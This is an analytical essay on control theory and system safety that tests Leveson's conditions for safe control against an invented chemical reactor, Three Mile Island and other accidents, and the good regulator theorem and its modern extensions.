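The U.S. Chemical Safety Board investigated a real case of too little cooling at Synthron, a company that was making a 6,080-pound batch of acrylic polymer. The rate at which the reaction released energy more than doubled and exceeded what the condenser could remove. Solvent vapour escaped into the building and exploded, killing one worker and injuring 14. The invented reactor behaves similarly. With 8 units of catalyst the cooling system has spare capacity, but with 16 it cannot keep the temperature within the limit.

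Kalman also considers inputs of limited strength. If a deviation does not grow by itself, even a weak input can correct it, whatever its size, given enough time. If the deviation grows by itself, the input can correct it only within a bounded region. Suppose, ignoring the catalyst, that heat sped up the reaction so that the excess temperature grew by a tenth at each step instead of shrinking. At an excess of 20 degrees, the reactor would gain 2 degrees a step and full cooling would remove 2. Full cooling could bring the temperature down from an excess of 19 degrees, but from 21 it would keep rising whatever the controller did.

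Trélat explains why the rank test, which he states for systems that change continuously, does not reflect any of this. The result depends on neither the starting point nor the time available, so a system that passes can reach any state from any other in an arbitrarily short time. This is possible only because the inputs have no limits. With limits, passing guarantees only that the controller can reach every state close to where the system would have gone by itself.

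The test also needs linear equations, which many systems do not have. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) treated conversations with generative AI models as a control process and estimated from samples which outputs a user could steer a model towards. It found that controllability was fragile and depended heavily on the experimental setting.

### What the action condition has to require

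Leveson's action condition is that the controller must be "able to affect the state of the system". Read literally, this is too weak, because a cooling system that could remove only a hundredth of a degree per step would meet it. The invented reactor shows that complete controllability in Kalman's sense is not necessary for safety, because it requires power over every variable, and not sufficient, because it allows inputs of any size and sign. Wahlström and Rollenhagen's wording comes closer to the right condition, since it requires inputs that take the system to desired states and, for safety, keep it out of unsafe ones.

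For safety, the controller must be able to move the variables in the constraint with enough force and soon enough to keep them within the limit. In Leveson's example, a driver brakes too late to avoid the car in front. The brakes work as designed but cannot stop the car in time. Cooling can also act too late in the reactor. With 12 units of catalyst, full cooling can hold the temperature at 4 degrees above the set point. But if the reactor starts at its set point and the cooling has no effect for the first six steps, the temperature reaches 11.2, which exceeds the limit. A five-step delay would be just short enough to stay within it.

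A controller can also have enough power to control the process but be unable to use it. If the reactor with 12 units of catalyst started at its set point and its cooling got stuck at half power, the temperature would cross the limit at the twelfth step. Something similar happened in England, where the instruction to freeze the controls kept the water flow low after the catalyst had gone in.

Whether cooling is strong enough depends on the amount of catalyst, which the cooling system cannot change. Another controller has to limit the catalyst, and it needs its own constraint. In the invented reactor, one rule would be that nobody may add catalyst beyond 15 units, and a second would be that cooling must reach full power before the temperature reaches its limit. Together, these rules guarantee that the temperature stays within the limit, which "the water valve must be open whenever the catalyst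 valve is open" does not. A careful designer would set the catalyst limit below 15 units. If the condenser might lose a quarter of its power, for instance because of dirt in the pipes, it could cope with at most 12.5 units.

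## The observability condition

A controller must know how much catalyst the invented reactor contains and how hot it is to follow the two safety rules. Leveson's fourth condition is that the controller can "ascertain" the state, but she does not define the word. Control theory has an exact definition of observability. A system is observable if someone who knows its equations can work out its starting state from a finite record of its inputs and outputs (the outputs might be instrument readings). The equations then give every later state, including the present one.

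### Working out what no instrument shows

Suppose the reactor's only instrument is a thermometer and the cooling is off. The thermometer reads 4 degrees above the set point, then 6 degrees one step later. Without catalyst, the excess would have shrunk by a tenth to 3.6, so the catalyst must have added 2.4 degrees. Each unit adds 0.2 degrees per step, so the reactor contains 12 units. In general,

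catalyst = (second reading − 0.9 × first reading) / 0.2.

If the cooling was on, the controller first adds the degrees it removed back to the second reading.

Now suppose the only instrument is a gauge that shows the amount of catalyst. It reads 12 every time, whatever the temperature, because in these equations the temperature has no effect on the catalyst. A reactor at its set point and one 30 degrees above it would always give the same readings.

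The rank test for observability generalises this comparison. The row *c* describes what the instrument measures, so it is (1, 0) for the thermometer and (0, 1) for the gauge. If the starting state is x<sub>0</sub> and there is no input, the first reading is *c*x<sub>0</sub> and the second is *c*Ax<sub>0</sub>, where A is the matrix that moves the state forward one step. These are two equations in two unknowns, and they have a single solution only if neither of the rows *c* and *c*A is a multiple of the other. Known inputs shift the readings by known amounts, so they don't affect the test.

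| Instrument | Row for the first reading | Row for the second reading | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer | (1, 0) | (0.9, 0.2) | 2 |
| Catalyst gauge | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |

With *n* state variables, the observability matrix has rows from *c* to *c*A<sup>*n*−1</sup>, and its rank must be *n* for the system to be observable. By this test, the reactor is observable through the thermometer but not through the gauge.

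A controller with only the gauge could still estimate the temperature, because the starting temperature has less and less effect over time. If the controller's first guess is 30 degrees out, its estimate will be less than 4 degrees out after 20 steps. But the improvement comes entirely from the equations. If a fire started under the vessel, the gauge would not show it and the estimate would be wrong.

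### Errors in the readings

The rank test assumes perfect instruments. Suppose instead that each temperature reading may be wrong by up to 1 degree. When the true temperatures are 4 and 6, the thermometer might show 5 and 5, which would imply 2.5 units of catalyst, or 3 and 7, which would imply 21.5. The true amount is 12, so the estimate can be 9.5 units out in either direction. An error in the second reading counts in full, an error in the first counts for nine tenths, and dividing by 0.2 multiplies both by five:

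(1 + 0.9) / 0.2 = 9.5.

A controller with this thermometer could not tell from two successive readings whether the catalyst was within its 15-unit limit, although the system passes the rank test.

Waiting longer between the two readings helps, because the effect of the catalyst builds up while the errors stay the same size.

| Steps between the two readings | Largest error in the catalyst estimate |
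|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 units |
| 3 | 3.2 units |
| 5 | 1.9 units |
| 10 | 1.0 unit |

With 20 units of catalyst, though, the reactor can cross its temperature limit at the seventh step, so a controller that waits ten steps for a good estimate may get it too late.

Real controllers have the same difficulty. Leveson gives the example of TCAS, an aircraft system that warns pilots of possible collisions. It calculates the distance to another aircraft from the time a message takes to travel there and back, and gets altitude from an altimeter, which may be slightly wrong. The theoretical rule for avoiding a collision uses true positions, but TCAS has only measured ones, some of which are out of date.

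### How much of the state a controller needs

A controller with a narrow task can work with much less information than the full state. Suppose someone else reliably keeps the catalyst at or below 15 units. The cooling system then needs only a switch that turns on full cooling whenever the temperature is more than 7 degrees above the set point. At exactly 7 degrees the cooling stays off, and with 15 units of catalyst the temperature reaches 9.3 at the next step. The switch then turns on the cooling, which keeps the temperature at or below the limit of 10.

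If the thermometer may be wrong by 1 degree, setting the switch to 6 degrees restores the guarantee. The switch needs 1 degree of margin to allow for the same error that made the catalyst estimate uncertain by 9.5 units.

The switch distinguishes only "above" from "below", the minimum needed for any choice. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a reference page on cybernetics, states that a controller choosing between two alternatives must be able to represent at least two possibilities. Leveson gives similar advice about displays for human operators, who often need to know only whether a value is over or under a limit. A dial with marked limits saves them from interpreting a number.

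A controller therefore needs to observe the part of the state that its own constraint covers, but somebody has to divide the constraints correctly among the controllers. The limit on the reactor's temperature does not cover the catalyst, yet the temperature alone does not show whether cooling will be strong enough later. Whoever enforces the catalyst rule needs to observe the catalyst, and the gauge that failed the rank test is the right instrument for that. Wahlström and Rollenhagen say that finding the variables most essential for safety is one of the crucial tasks in controlling it. If an analyst leaves one out, every controller may be able to observe everything it is responsible for while nobody observes the missing variable.

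### The measuring channel

Leveson cites a basic principle of system theory, that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". If the reactor's thermometer always reads 1 degree low, even a perfect controller will hold the reactor 1 degree too warm, and the readings will not show the error.

The principle is a little too strong if taken literally. A controller can average many readings, and if their errors are random, the average will be more accurate than any one of them. A reactor with no catalyst also drifts back to its set point without any measurement. The channel limits how much the controller can add to what the process does by itself, much as a regulator's capacity to regulate, by Ashby's theorem, cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication.

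The record of inputs matters as much as the readings. Suppose the reactor contains 12 units of catalyst and is 4 degrees above its set point. The controller commands the cooling system to remove 2 degrees, but the cooling sticks and removes nothing, so the temperature rises to 6 degrees above the set point. If the controller assumes that the command worked, it adds the 2 degrees back in its calculation and concludes that there are 22 units of catalyst, mistaking a cooling fault for extra catalyst. A gauge showing 12 units would contradict that estimate.

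### The valve at Three Mile Island

Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania made a mistake of this kind in 1979. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, a fault in the non-nuclear part of the plant led to an automatic shutdown. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. Control room instruments indicated that it was closed, so the staff did not know that cooling water was escaping through it as steam.

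The indicator light showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close. Leveson uses the accident as an example of feedback that reports a command instead of its effect, but she reverses the command. In her description, the operators command a valve to open and wrongly believe that it has opened.

Her description does fit an explosion in a US Air Force system. Leveson reports that an operator sent a command to open a relief valve, then left the backup valve closed because two lights on the control board indicated that the relief valve had opened. It had never moved. The lights' circuit detected the signal at the valve, not the valve's position. An extensive safety analysis had found that the two valves were unlikely to fail together, but it did not cover design errors in the wiring. Leveson's rule is that the controller needs feedback on the effect of every command it sends.

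At Three Mile Island, no instrument directly measured the water over the reactor core. Such a measurement could have revealed the leak's effect, whatever the light showed. Nobody had seen a need for it because the vessel that held the core was always full in normal operation. The staff relied on the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure in the cooling system, and assumed that if this level was high enough, water covered the core too. During the accident, that assumption was wrong. Worried that the pressurizer would fill up completely, the staff cut back the emergency cooling water. They had also turned off the main coolant pumps, which had started to vibrate as the pressure dropped. The core overheated and partly melted.

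The staff had plenty of signals during the accident. Leveson writes that more than a hundred alarm lights were on, with little to show which had come on first, and that the computer's printouts ran hours behind events. A shift supervisor testified that the control room never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. A measuring channel includes the people who read it, and extra alarms can reduce how much they take in.

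### What operators lost with direct contact

Operators once stood close to the machines they controlled. The safety researcher Richard Cook, in an account that Leveson summarises, points out that they could feel vibration and heat and hear changes in sound. Their displays were physically connected to the process, so they showed their own condition as well as the machine's. When a gauge needle flickered in the cab of a train, the driver could tell that the engine valves were opening and closing, that the gauge was connected, and that its pointer was free to move.

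Electromechanical controls let operators work from further away, so designers had to construct a picture of the process for them. This meant deciding in advance what operators would need to know in every situation. If designers did not foresee a situation, they probably would not provide the information for dealing with it either. The missing water-level instrument at Three Mile Island fits this description well.

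Newer displays can also make their own faults harder to notice. One nuclear plant replaced the analogue equipment that displayed its alarms with a digital version, and skipped the safety analysis because the new equipment did the same job. The old screens went blank when the equipment failed, so the operators noticed immediately. When the digital version failed, its screens froze, and the operators kept looking at what seemed to be a working display.

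Leveson concludes that people cannot supervise automation if all their information about it comes from the automation itself. In June 1980, US command headquarters received two warnings of a major nuclear attack, three days apart. A computer chip had failed in equipment that continuously sent messages to test the communication lines. Each message was supposed to report zero missiles, but the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Officers could tell the warnings were false because they could contact the satellites and radars directly, and these had detected nothing. Leveson notes that designers have since been removing many such direct links in the belief that computer displays are enough.

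An independent source also has to survive the fault it is meant to reveal. When an engine came off the wing of a DC-10 airliner, it cut control cables and hydraulic lines, and the damage disabled the warnings that the aircraft was close to stalling. Leveson thinks the crew might have saved the aircraft if they had had those warnings.

### Sensing the cause or the error

All these instruments measure the process after a disturbance has affected it. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, call regulation error-controlled if the regulator gets information about a disturbance only through its effect on the process. They call it cause-controlled if the information comes directly from the disturbance.

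Their example is a cow, whose body uses both kinds of control. When its blood temperature falls, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver generate more heat, which is error control. But if experimenters put a sensitive thermometer in the brain and blow ice-cold air past the cow, the temperature there rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin detect the cold air and the body responds before the blood can cool.

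Suppose the reactor has no catalyst and workers sometimes pour in a warm load that raises its temperature by 2 degrees. A controller with a thermometer in the feed pipe can remove 2 degrees as the load arrives, which keeps the temperature at the set point. A controller with a thermometer only in the vessel cannot respond until the reactor is 2 degrees too warm.

A quicker controller would reduce this error but, as Ashby showed in 1956, could not eliminate it. If the temperature never changed, the thermometer would give the same reading whether or not a warm load had arrived, and the controller would do nothing to cancel the extra heat. The controller could eliminate the error only if it received information about the load from another source, such as a timetable. Conant and Ashby state the result in terms of entropy. Under error control, the uncertainty about the outcome cannot fall to zero,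 while under cause control it can, at least in principle.

"Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" calls error control "primitive and demonstrably inferior". That is fair if the regulator can sense every disturbance that matters, but few can. The thermometer in the feed pipe detects only warm loads, while the one in the vessel responds to heat from any source, including unforeseen ones. The cow benefits from keeping its error-controlled centre as a backup for the same reason.

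Error control can also be good enough for a safety constraint, because the constraint tolerates small errors. It works only if the controller can detect errors while they are still small enough to survive.

An industry that learns about safety only from its accidents has no such errors to work with, because the first signal it gets is the loss itself. As it becomes safer, it has fewer accidents to learn from. If 100 plants each have a one in 1,000 chance of a serious accident in a year, the industry will have one about every ten years. If it makes its plants ten times safer, it will have one about every century. By then the plants may be very different. Leveson writes that new technology once took an average of thirty years to get from discovery to market, but now takes two or three and may be obsolete in five.

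One remedy is to look for causes in advance through hazard analysis, which Leveson describes as investigating an accident before it occurs. But like the thermometer in the feed pipe, this covers only the causes that the analysts think of. Another remedy is to learn from smaller errors. The NRC reports that after Three Mile Island, plant operators set up programmes to identify important safety problems early and to share operating experience so that others could act on it quickly.

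Small errors help only if people draw the right lesson from them. The relief valve at Three Mile Island had already stuck open once, a year before the accident, and the plant responded by installing the indicator light.

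## The model condition and the good regulator theorem

Leveson's model condition concerns how a controller uses readings, such as the one the indicator light gave operators at Three Mile Island. To use a reading, the controller has to predict what the process will do next and how its own actions will change that.

### What a process model contains

Whether the controller is a person or a machine, Leveson requires its process model to contain the same three types of information. In the invented reactor, they would look like this:

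| Part of the model | In the invented reactor | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Required relationships among the variables, which Leveson calls the control laws | At most 15 units of catalyst; at most 10 degrees above the set point | The safety constraints |
| Current state | 12 units of catalyst; 4 degrees above the set point | Feedback |
| Ways the process can change state | Next temperature = 0.9 × temperature + 0.2 × catalyst − cooling | Design work, tests and experience |

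The required relationships in the model repeat the goal condition, and the current state depends on the observability condition. The model condition adds only the ways the process can change. Knowing these lets a controller estimate the effect of an action before taking it.

Leveson applies the condition at every level of the hierarchy. The manager of an oil refinery may need a model of how well staff maintain the safety equipment, how much safety training they have had, and whether they follow the safety requirements. The oil company's chief executive needs far less detail about each refinery but a broader view of safety across the company.

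No model is complete in an absolute sense. Leveson asks only that models be "complete enough that no safety constraints are violated when they are used". By this standard, a model can be very small. For example, the switch that turns on full cooling above 7 degrees has no record of the catalyst and no equation for the temperature. Its model is complete enough, but only while another controller keeps the catalyst at or below 15 units.

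Delays make prediction more important. Suppose each cooling command takes effect one step late. With 15 units of catalyst and a reading of exactly 7 degrees, the temperature would rise to 9.3 and then 11.4 degrees, which is over the limit. A controller that contained the equation as its model could predict the temperature two steps ahead and start cooling in time. Alternatively, a designer could use the same model once, to lower the switching temperature to 5 degrees, and leave the model out of the controller.

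### The good regulator theorem

Leveson cites a 1970 article by Conant and Ashby for the model condition. The article contains the result now called the good regulator theorem and is still highly regarded. In *Requisite Complexity*, a commentary for the collection *Foundational Papers in Complexity Science*, Crutchfield connects it with current research on complex systems.

Conant and Ashby point out that if a regulator must have a model, an engineer designing one for airport traffic can start by building a model without worrying that the work might be useless. They also thought the theorem showed that the brain must model its environment, because it acts as a regulator for its owner's survival.

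In their setup, the system is in some state S, the regulator takes some action R, and the two together determine the outcome Z. They mention several ways to define success. The outcome could have to fall within a set of good outcomes, or the average error could have to be small. They choose a third definition, under which regulation succeeds when the entropy of the outcomes,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

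is as low as possible. Entropy also works for outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawler's net.

Take a room whose climate system can heat, cool or stay off. Days are cold, mild or hot, and each kind is equally likely.

| Day | Heat | Off | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | comfortable | chilly | freezing |
| Mild | warm | comfortable | chilly |
| Hot | sweltering | warm | comfortable |

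A regulator that heats on cold days, stays off on mild days and cools on hot days always makes the room comfortable, so the entropy of the outcome is 0. A regulator that always stays off leaves the room chilly, comfortable or warm with equal probability, so the entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

Now suppose the regulator matches its action to the day, except that it stays off on one cold day in four. The room is chilly with probability 1/12 and comfortable with probability 11/12, which gives an entropy of 0.41 bits. Heating on every cold day would move that 1/12 probability from "chilly" to "comfortable" and reduce the entropy to 0.

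The proof generalises this step. If two outcomes have probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, moving a little probability from the second to the first changes the entropy at the rate log₂(*p*<sub>2</sub>/*p*<sub>1</sub>). This is negative whenever *p*<sub>1</sub> is larger, so making two probabilities more unequal always lowers the entropy. If a regulator in some state sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another, it could lower the entropy by always taking the action with the likelier outcome, or either action if the outcomes are equally likely. Such a regulator is therefore not optimal. This proves the article's lemma that, in any given state, all the actions an optimal regulator might take lead to the same outcome.

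An optimal regulator may still choose at random among actions with the same effect. If the room had a gas heater and an electric one that worked equally well, the regulator could choose between them at random on cold days and the entropy would still be 0. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator unnecessarily complex. Their theorem is only that the simplest optimal regulator takes exactly one action in each state, so its actions are a function of the system's states.

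Conant and Ashby get from "function" to "model" by definition. Before the proof, they go through things that people call models, from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral to a subway map on which only the connections are right. They find no natural boundary between models and everything else, and they admit that adjusting the definitions could make almost any claim true, including their title. They then count a regulator as a model of a system if some mapping turns the system's states into the regulator's actions. Even under this definition the title is too strong, because the coin-tossing regulator is, as they concede, optimal but not a model.

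### What the theorem leaves out

The proof describes a regulator by the probability of each action given the system's true state. Wentworth (2021) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that this assumes the regulator has perfect information about the state. The theorem therefore assumes Leveson's observability condition. If the climate system could detect only whether a day was hot, it would have to treat cold and mild days alike, and the lowest entropy it could reach would be 0.92 bits.

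This gap is fairly easy to close. Wentworth shows that the proof still works if the regulator can determine the state exactly from its inputs. If it can't, and success means the highest expected benefit instead of the lowest entropy, the simplest optimal regulator acts on the probability of each state given its inputs. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a post from January 2025, extends the result to regulators with imperfect observations and to outcomes affected by noise.

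A deeper problem is that minimal entropy is a poor definition of success. Suppose the climate system had a fourth setting, a furnace that heated the room to 60 degrees whatever the weather. A regulator that always used the furnace would have an entropy of 0 and would count as optimal, because the definition contains no goal. Minimizing entropy is also too strict a requirement for safety. If chilly, comfortable and warm rooms are all acceptable, a system that is always off satisfies the constraint every day, although its entropy is 1.58 bits. The theorem is about the best regulators, whereas a safety constraint only requires an adequate one. Conant and Ashby's alternative, a set of good outcomes, would have been closer to what Leveson needs.

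The furnace example shows another weakness in the theorem. The furnace's regulator takes the same action in every state, but a constant action is still a function of the state, so the regulator counts as a model of the weather. The same is true of the regulator in a cellar that is comfortable every day with the system off. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, make this objection and conclude that the theorem gives no meaningful evidence of a model. Wentworth gives the opposite example, a regulator that counts as a model although it only copies the state of a complicated system to its output.

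Finally, the theorem concerns only what a regulator does, not what is inside it. Three lines of instructions (if cold, heat; if mild, stay off; if hot, cool) make a perfect regulator for the room. They do not include how quickly the room warms or even that heating warms it. In Leveson's terms, they use the current state but contain none of the ways the process can change. Ashby's 1956 game had left open whether a regulator could follow the right rule without a model. The 1970 article answers the question only by calling the rule a model.

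People still cite the theorem for the stronger claim. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which argues against using the theorem to show that machines are conscious, fully accepts that regulation needs internal models. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) credits the article with inspiring many people but considers its premises highly unlikely to hold in real settings.

### When a regulator has to remember

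Wentworth calls the article's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen on any mathematics paper, and offers a theorem that comes closer to what the title claims. In his theorem, the regulator receives information in two rounds. It can keep only a summary of the first round, and it has to act after the second.

Imagine a caretaker who checks several weather instruments in the evening and decides the next morning whether to heat a hall. Heating costs 1. If the day is cold and the hall is unheated, the loss depends on who has booked it, which the caretaker learns only in the morning. Heating is worthwhile if the probability of a cold day times the loss is more than 1.

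If the loss is always 2, the caretaker should heat whenever the probability is above 0.5. A note saying "heat" or "don't heat" is enough, so evenings with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 can have the same note. But if the loss might also be 1.25, the threshold for a booking with that loss is 0.8, and the caretaker has to tell those two evenings apart. If the loss could be any number above 1, the note has to contain the probability itself, though it can still leave out the instrument readings.

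Wentworth proves the general version under four conditions:

- the regulator makes the best possible decisions
- information arrives at different times, so the regulator has to store some of it
- storage is costly, so the regulator keeps as little as it can
- the later information can set many different problems, enough that any two different beliefs about the state would sometimes call for different actions

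The stored summary must then be equivalent to the probabilities of the system's possible states, given the early information. This is a model in a fairly ordinary sense, because the regulator has to keep it stored between the two rounds.

The conditions are demanding, however. A caretaker with a large notebook could copy out every reading and do the calculation in the morning. The summary is also mainly an estimate of the current state, and it covers how halls lose heat only if the caretaker is unsure about that.

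### The internal model principle

In the mid-1970s, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a separate theorem with a similar name, which control engineers call the internal model principle. *Adaptation Implies Internal Model*, a note by the mathematician Eduardo Sontag, states roughly that a system that adapts to a whole class of outside signals must contain a part that can generate every signal in that class.

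The invented reactor illustrates this if its cooling system has no limits and can also heat. Suppose the controller removes 0.4 degrees per step for each degree above the set point. With 5 units of catalyst, which add 1 degree per step, the temperature settles 2 degrees too high. With 8 units, it settles 3.2 degrees too high. The controller cannot get rid of the error, because with no error it would provide no cooling.

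The controller can also keep a running total. At each step, it adds a tenth of the current error to the total, then removes extra degrees equal to the total. The total grows until the error is zero and then stays constant. It settles at 1 with 5 units of catalyst and at 1.6 with 8 units, and in both cases the reactor ends up exactly at its set point. The heat from the catalyst is a constant disturbance, and the running total serves as the internal model because it can produce any constant by itself. If the disturbance were sunshine that rises and falls every day, the controller would also need a part that oscillates with the same period.

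So the internal model is a model of the disturbance. A summary quoted in *Asymptotic tracking by funnel control with internal models* (2023) calls it "a model of the outside world". *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) describes the requirement as putting a copy of the environment in the controller. The running total contains neither the 0.9 nor the 0.2 from the reactor's equation. It would still bring the error to zero if the reactor lost a fifth of its excess heat at each step instead of a tenth. Leveson's process model describes the process itself, so the principle supports a different condition from hers.

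The principle also needs assumptions because, as Sontag's note explains, a system that always outputs zero regulates perfectly without containing a model of anything. Francis and Wonham ruled out such cases by considering linear systems whose regulation survives small changes in their parameters. A later version of the note, *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, assumes that the system can detect the signals. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) states the assumptions more abstractly. One is that the environment receives no input from the controller or the process, which is true of weather but not of an attacker who watches the controller and adapts.

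The principle's larger limitation for safety is that it concerns only errors that shrink to zero. With 8 units of catalyst, the simple controller without a running total left the reactor 3.2 degrees too warm, well below the limit of 10.

### Beliefs that an observer attributes

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) replaces minimal entropy with a definition that fits safety constraints much better. It starts with a set of good states, which can include conditions on both the controller and its environment. A controller is a good regulator if the good states contain a set of starting points that the combined system, once inside, never leaves. Such a set is close to the control-invariant sets that engineers use for safety, except that the controller is already fixed.

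Their theorem states that a controller is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret each of its internal states as a "belief" so that two conditions hold. A belief here is a set of states that the environment might be in. The beliefs must change after each action and sensor reading as a reasonable person's would, although the person may forget things. They must also always imply that the goal is met.

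The cooling switch has two internal states, on and off. When it is off, an observer can attribute to it the belief that the temperature is at most 7 degrees above the set point and that there are at most 15 units of catalyst. When it is on, the observer can attribute to it the belief that the temperature is between 7 and 10 degrees above the set point, with the same limit on catalyst. These beliefs follow correctly from one step to the next, and all of them satisfy the constraint. But nothing in the switch records the amount of catalyst, so the observer supplied that part of the beliefs from knowledge of the plant.

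This theorem covers every good regulator, including those that seem to have no model, but it uses a much weaker idea of a model. A doorstop, for example, has only one internal state, but an observer can attribute to it the unchanging belief that the door is where it should be. Virgo and colleagues, who give this example, call such models trivial and contrast them with a detective's model, in which beliefs change in complicated ways with the evidence. The observer also chooses where the controller ends, what its goal is and which set of safe starting points to use, so one controller can have several valid interpretations.

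They reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers must begin by building a model. That seems right, since a person can make a doorstop without a theory of doors. The proof also covers only deterministic systems that change in steps, and they do not think it obviously extends to random systems.

### Agents with many goals

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove a stronger result about agents that can pursue many different goals. It applies to environments with a finite number of states, where every state can be reached from every other and the probabilities of moving between states stay the same. The agent sees the full state and does not act at random.

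Suppose a valve opens with probability *p* each time an agent commands it. The agent must choose between starting with action A, which succeeds if the valve opens at most *k* times in the next 100 commands, and starting with action B, which succeeds if it opens more than *k* times. A capable agent picks the action more likely to succeed. If *p* is 0.9, it picks B when *k* is small and changes to A when *k* reaches about 90. An observer who knows nothing about the valve can therefore estimate *p* by varying *k* and watching where the choice changes.

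The theorem does this for every transition in the environment. If the agent can handle goals with up to *n* successive parts, and its probability of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, then the error in each estimated probability is at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For *p* = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, the bound is 0.25 when *n* is 11, 0.08 when *n* is 101 and 0.025 when *n* is 1,001. The choices of an agent that succeeds at longer tasks must therefore contain a more accurate description of its environment. That description covers how the process can change state, the part of Leveson's model that Conant and Ashby's theorem leaves out.

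An experiment suggests that the theorem's assumptions can be loosened. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The bound is least informative for rare transitions, and many accidents begin with one. With *n* = 101 and δ = 0.2, the bound for a transition with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is 0.005, five times the probability. An agent could perform this well and still behave as if the transition never happened. Richens and colleagues note that agents with imperfect success or limited horizons need not learn such rare transitions.

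They also prove that an agent needs no model if all its goals concern only the next state. Such an agent can choose perfectly while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. Their main theorem shows that the information is in the agent's choices, but not that the agent uses it to plan. This is compatible with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit representation of it. An agent's choices might together amount to a model even if the agent has no recognisable model inside it.

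*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act at random and see only part of their environment, provided δ is below one half. Oddly, the extended result applies even when all the states look identical to the agent, because the goals refer to the real states. The agent can then achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. A penalty for taking a long time might also make the theorem false. Observability and the model are therefore still hard to separate, even in the newest results.

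### The governor and other simple controllers

The centrifugal governor on a steam engine is a classic example of control without an explicit model. The engine turns a spindle that carries two weights on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the weights swing outwards, and a linkage attached to the arms partly closes the throttle. When a heavier load slows the engine, the weights drop and the throttle opens. The engine then settles at a slightly lower speed than before, as the simple reactor controller settled a little too warm.

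Whether the governor is a counterexample depends on what counts as a model. The angle of the arms follows the engine's speed, and the throttle follows the angle, so the governor meets Conant and Ashby's definition. But if a reading of the current speed counts as a model, the model condition adds nothing to the observability condition. If a model must also include how the engine responds to steam, the governor controls the speed without one, so control does not require a model inside the controller.

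The same choice arises for the cooling switch and for many systems in artificial life research. Virgo and colleagues cite the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, who described imaginary vehicles with sensors wired almost directly to their motors. Such a vehicle can drive towards a light without a map of where the light is.

Leveson's own example, the thermostat, has the same difficulty. Its process model has "perhaps a few control laws", and without them it contains only a goal and a measurement. The thermostat satisfies her condition because she calls these a model.

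### What remains of the condition

Not every controller has to contain a model of how its process changes. But where no single action suits every state, the controller's actions must vary with the state in a way that suits the process. This weaker claim is the sound part of Conant and Ashby's theorem, and it does not require minimal entropy.

This fit between rule and process may come from a model inside the controller, from a model that the designers used but left out of the controller, as with the cooling switch, or from trial and error. Somebody could find a good setting for the switch by trying different numbers, without knowing the reactor's equation. That method is sensible for a living-room thermostat but bad for a reactor, because some of the failed trials would be accidents, and past success would not show how the switch would behave with an untried amount of catalyst.

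A controller needs its own model when nobody can work out all the right responses for it beforehand. The theorems of Wentworth and of Richens and colleagues both assume this kind of variety. In Wentworth's theorem, the regulator does not know in advance which problem it will face, and in the theorem of Richens and colleagues, the agent has to be good at many long tasks. Neither theorem applies to a device with one fixed goal and an immediate response. Delays are another reason for a controller to have a model when conditions vary, because a fixed switch has to allow for the worst case every time, while a controller with the equation can respond to the actual amount of catalyst.

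Leveson's condition is therefore much more convincing for operators and managers than for thermostats. Designers usually automate the responses they can specify in advance and leave the rest to people. An operator facing a combination of faults that no procedure covers has to predict what each available action would do, and a list of rules cannot supply those predictions.

Simple controllers can work without a model only while the process stays as their designers expected. If a new recipe put 20 units of catalyst into the reactor, the cooling switch would keep working as before while the reactor overheated. Only somebody who knew why the switch was set to 7 degrees could have predicted this from the recipe.

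## How each class of control flaw relates to the four conditions

Asynchronous evolution occurs when one part of a system changes and the parts that depend on it do not. For example, a new recipe with 20 units of catalyst makes the cooling switch ineffective even though nobody has changed the switch. Leveson took the term from Leplat, who studied accidents in heavy industry, and included it in the classification of control flaws that she published in 2004 and revised for her 2011 book. Most flaws in the classification violate at least one of the four conditions, but some can occur when all four hold, so the conditions do not cover everything a controller needs.

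### The two classifications

In both the 2004 paper and the 2011 book, Leveson examines how each part of the control loop could contribute to an accident. The paper sorts the flaws into three numbered groups: the controller issues the wrong commands, the commands are carried out badly, or feedback is missing or inadequate. The book puts the numbers 1 to 4 on a diagram of the loop.

| Flaw | 2004 paper | 2011 book | Condition it violates |
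|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has identified the hazard | 1.1 | No class of its own | Goal |
| Instructions or other inputs from outside the loop are wrong or missing | No class of its own | 1 | Goal, if the input sets a constraint |
| The control algorithm does not enforce the constraint | 1.2.1 | 2 | Not necessarily any |
| The process model is inconsistent, incomplete or incorrect | 1.2.2 | 3 | Model |
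| Several controllers coordinate badly | 1.2.3 | A separate heading without a number | Not necessarily any |
| A command goes astray | 2.1 | 4 | Action |
| The actuator works badly | 2.2 | 4 | Action |
| A command takes effect late | 2.3 | 4 | Action |
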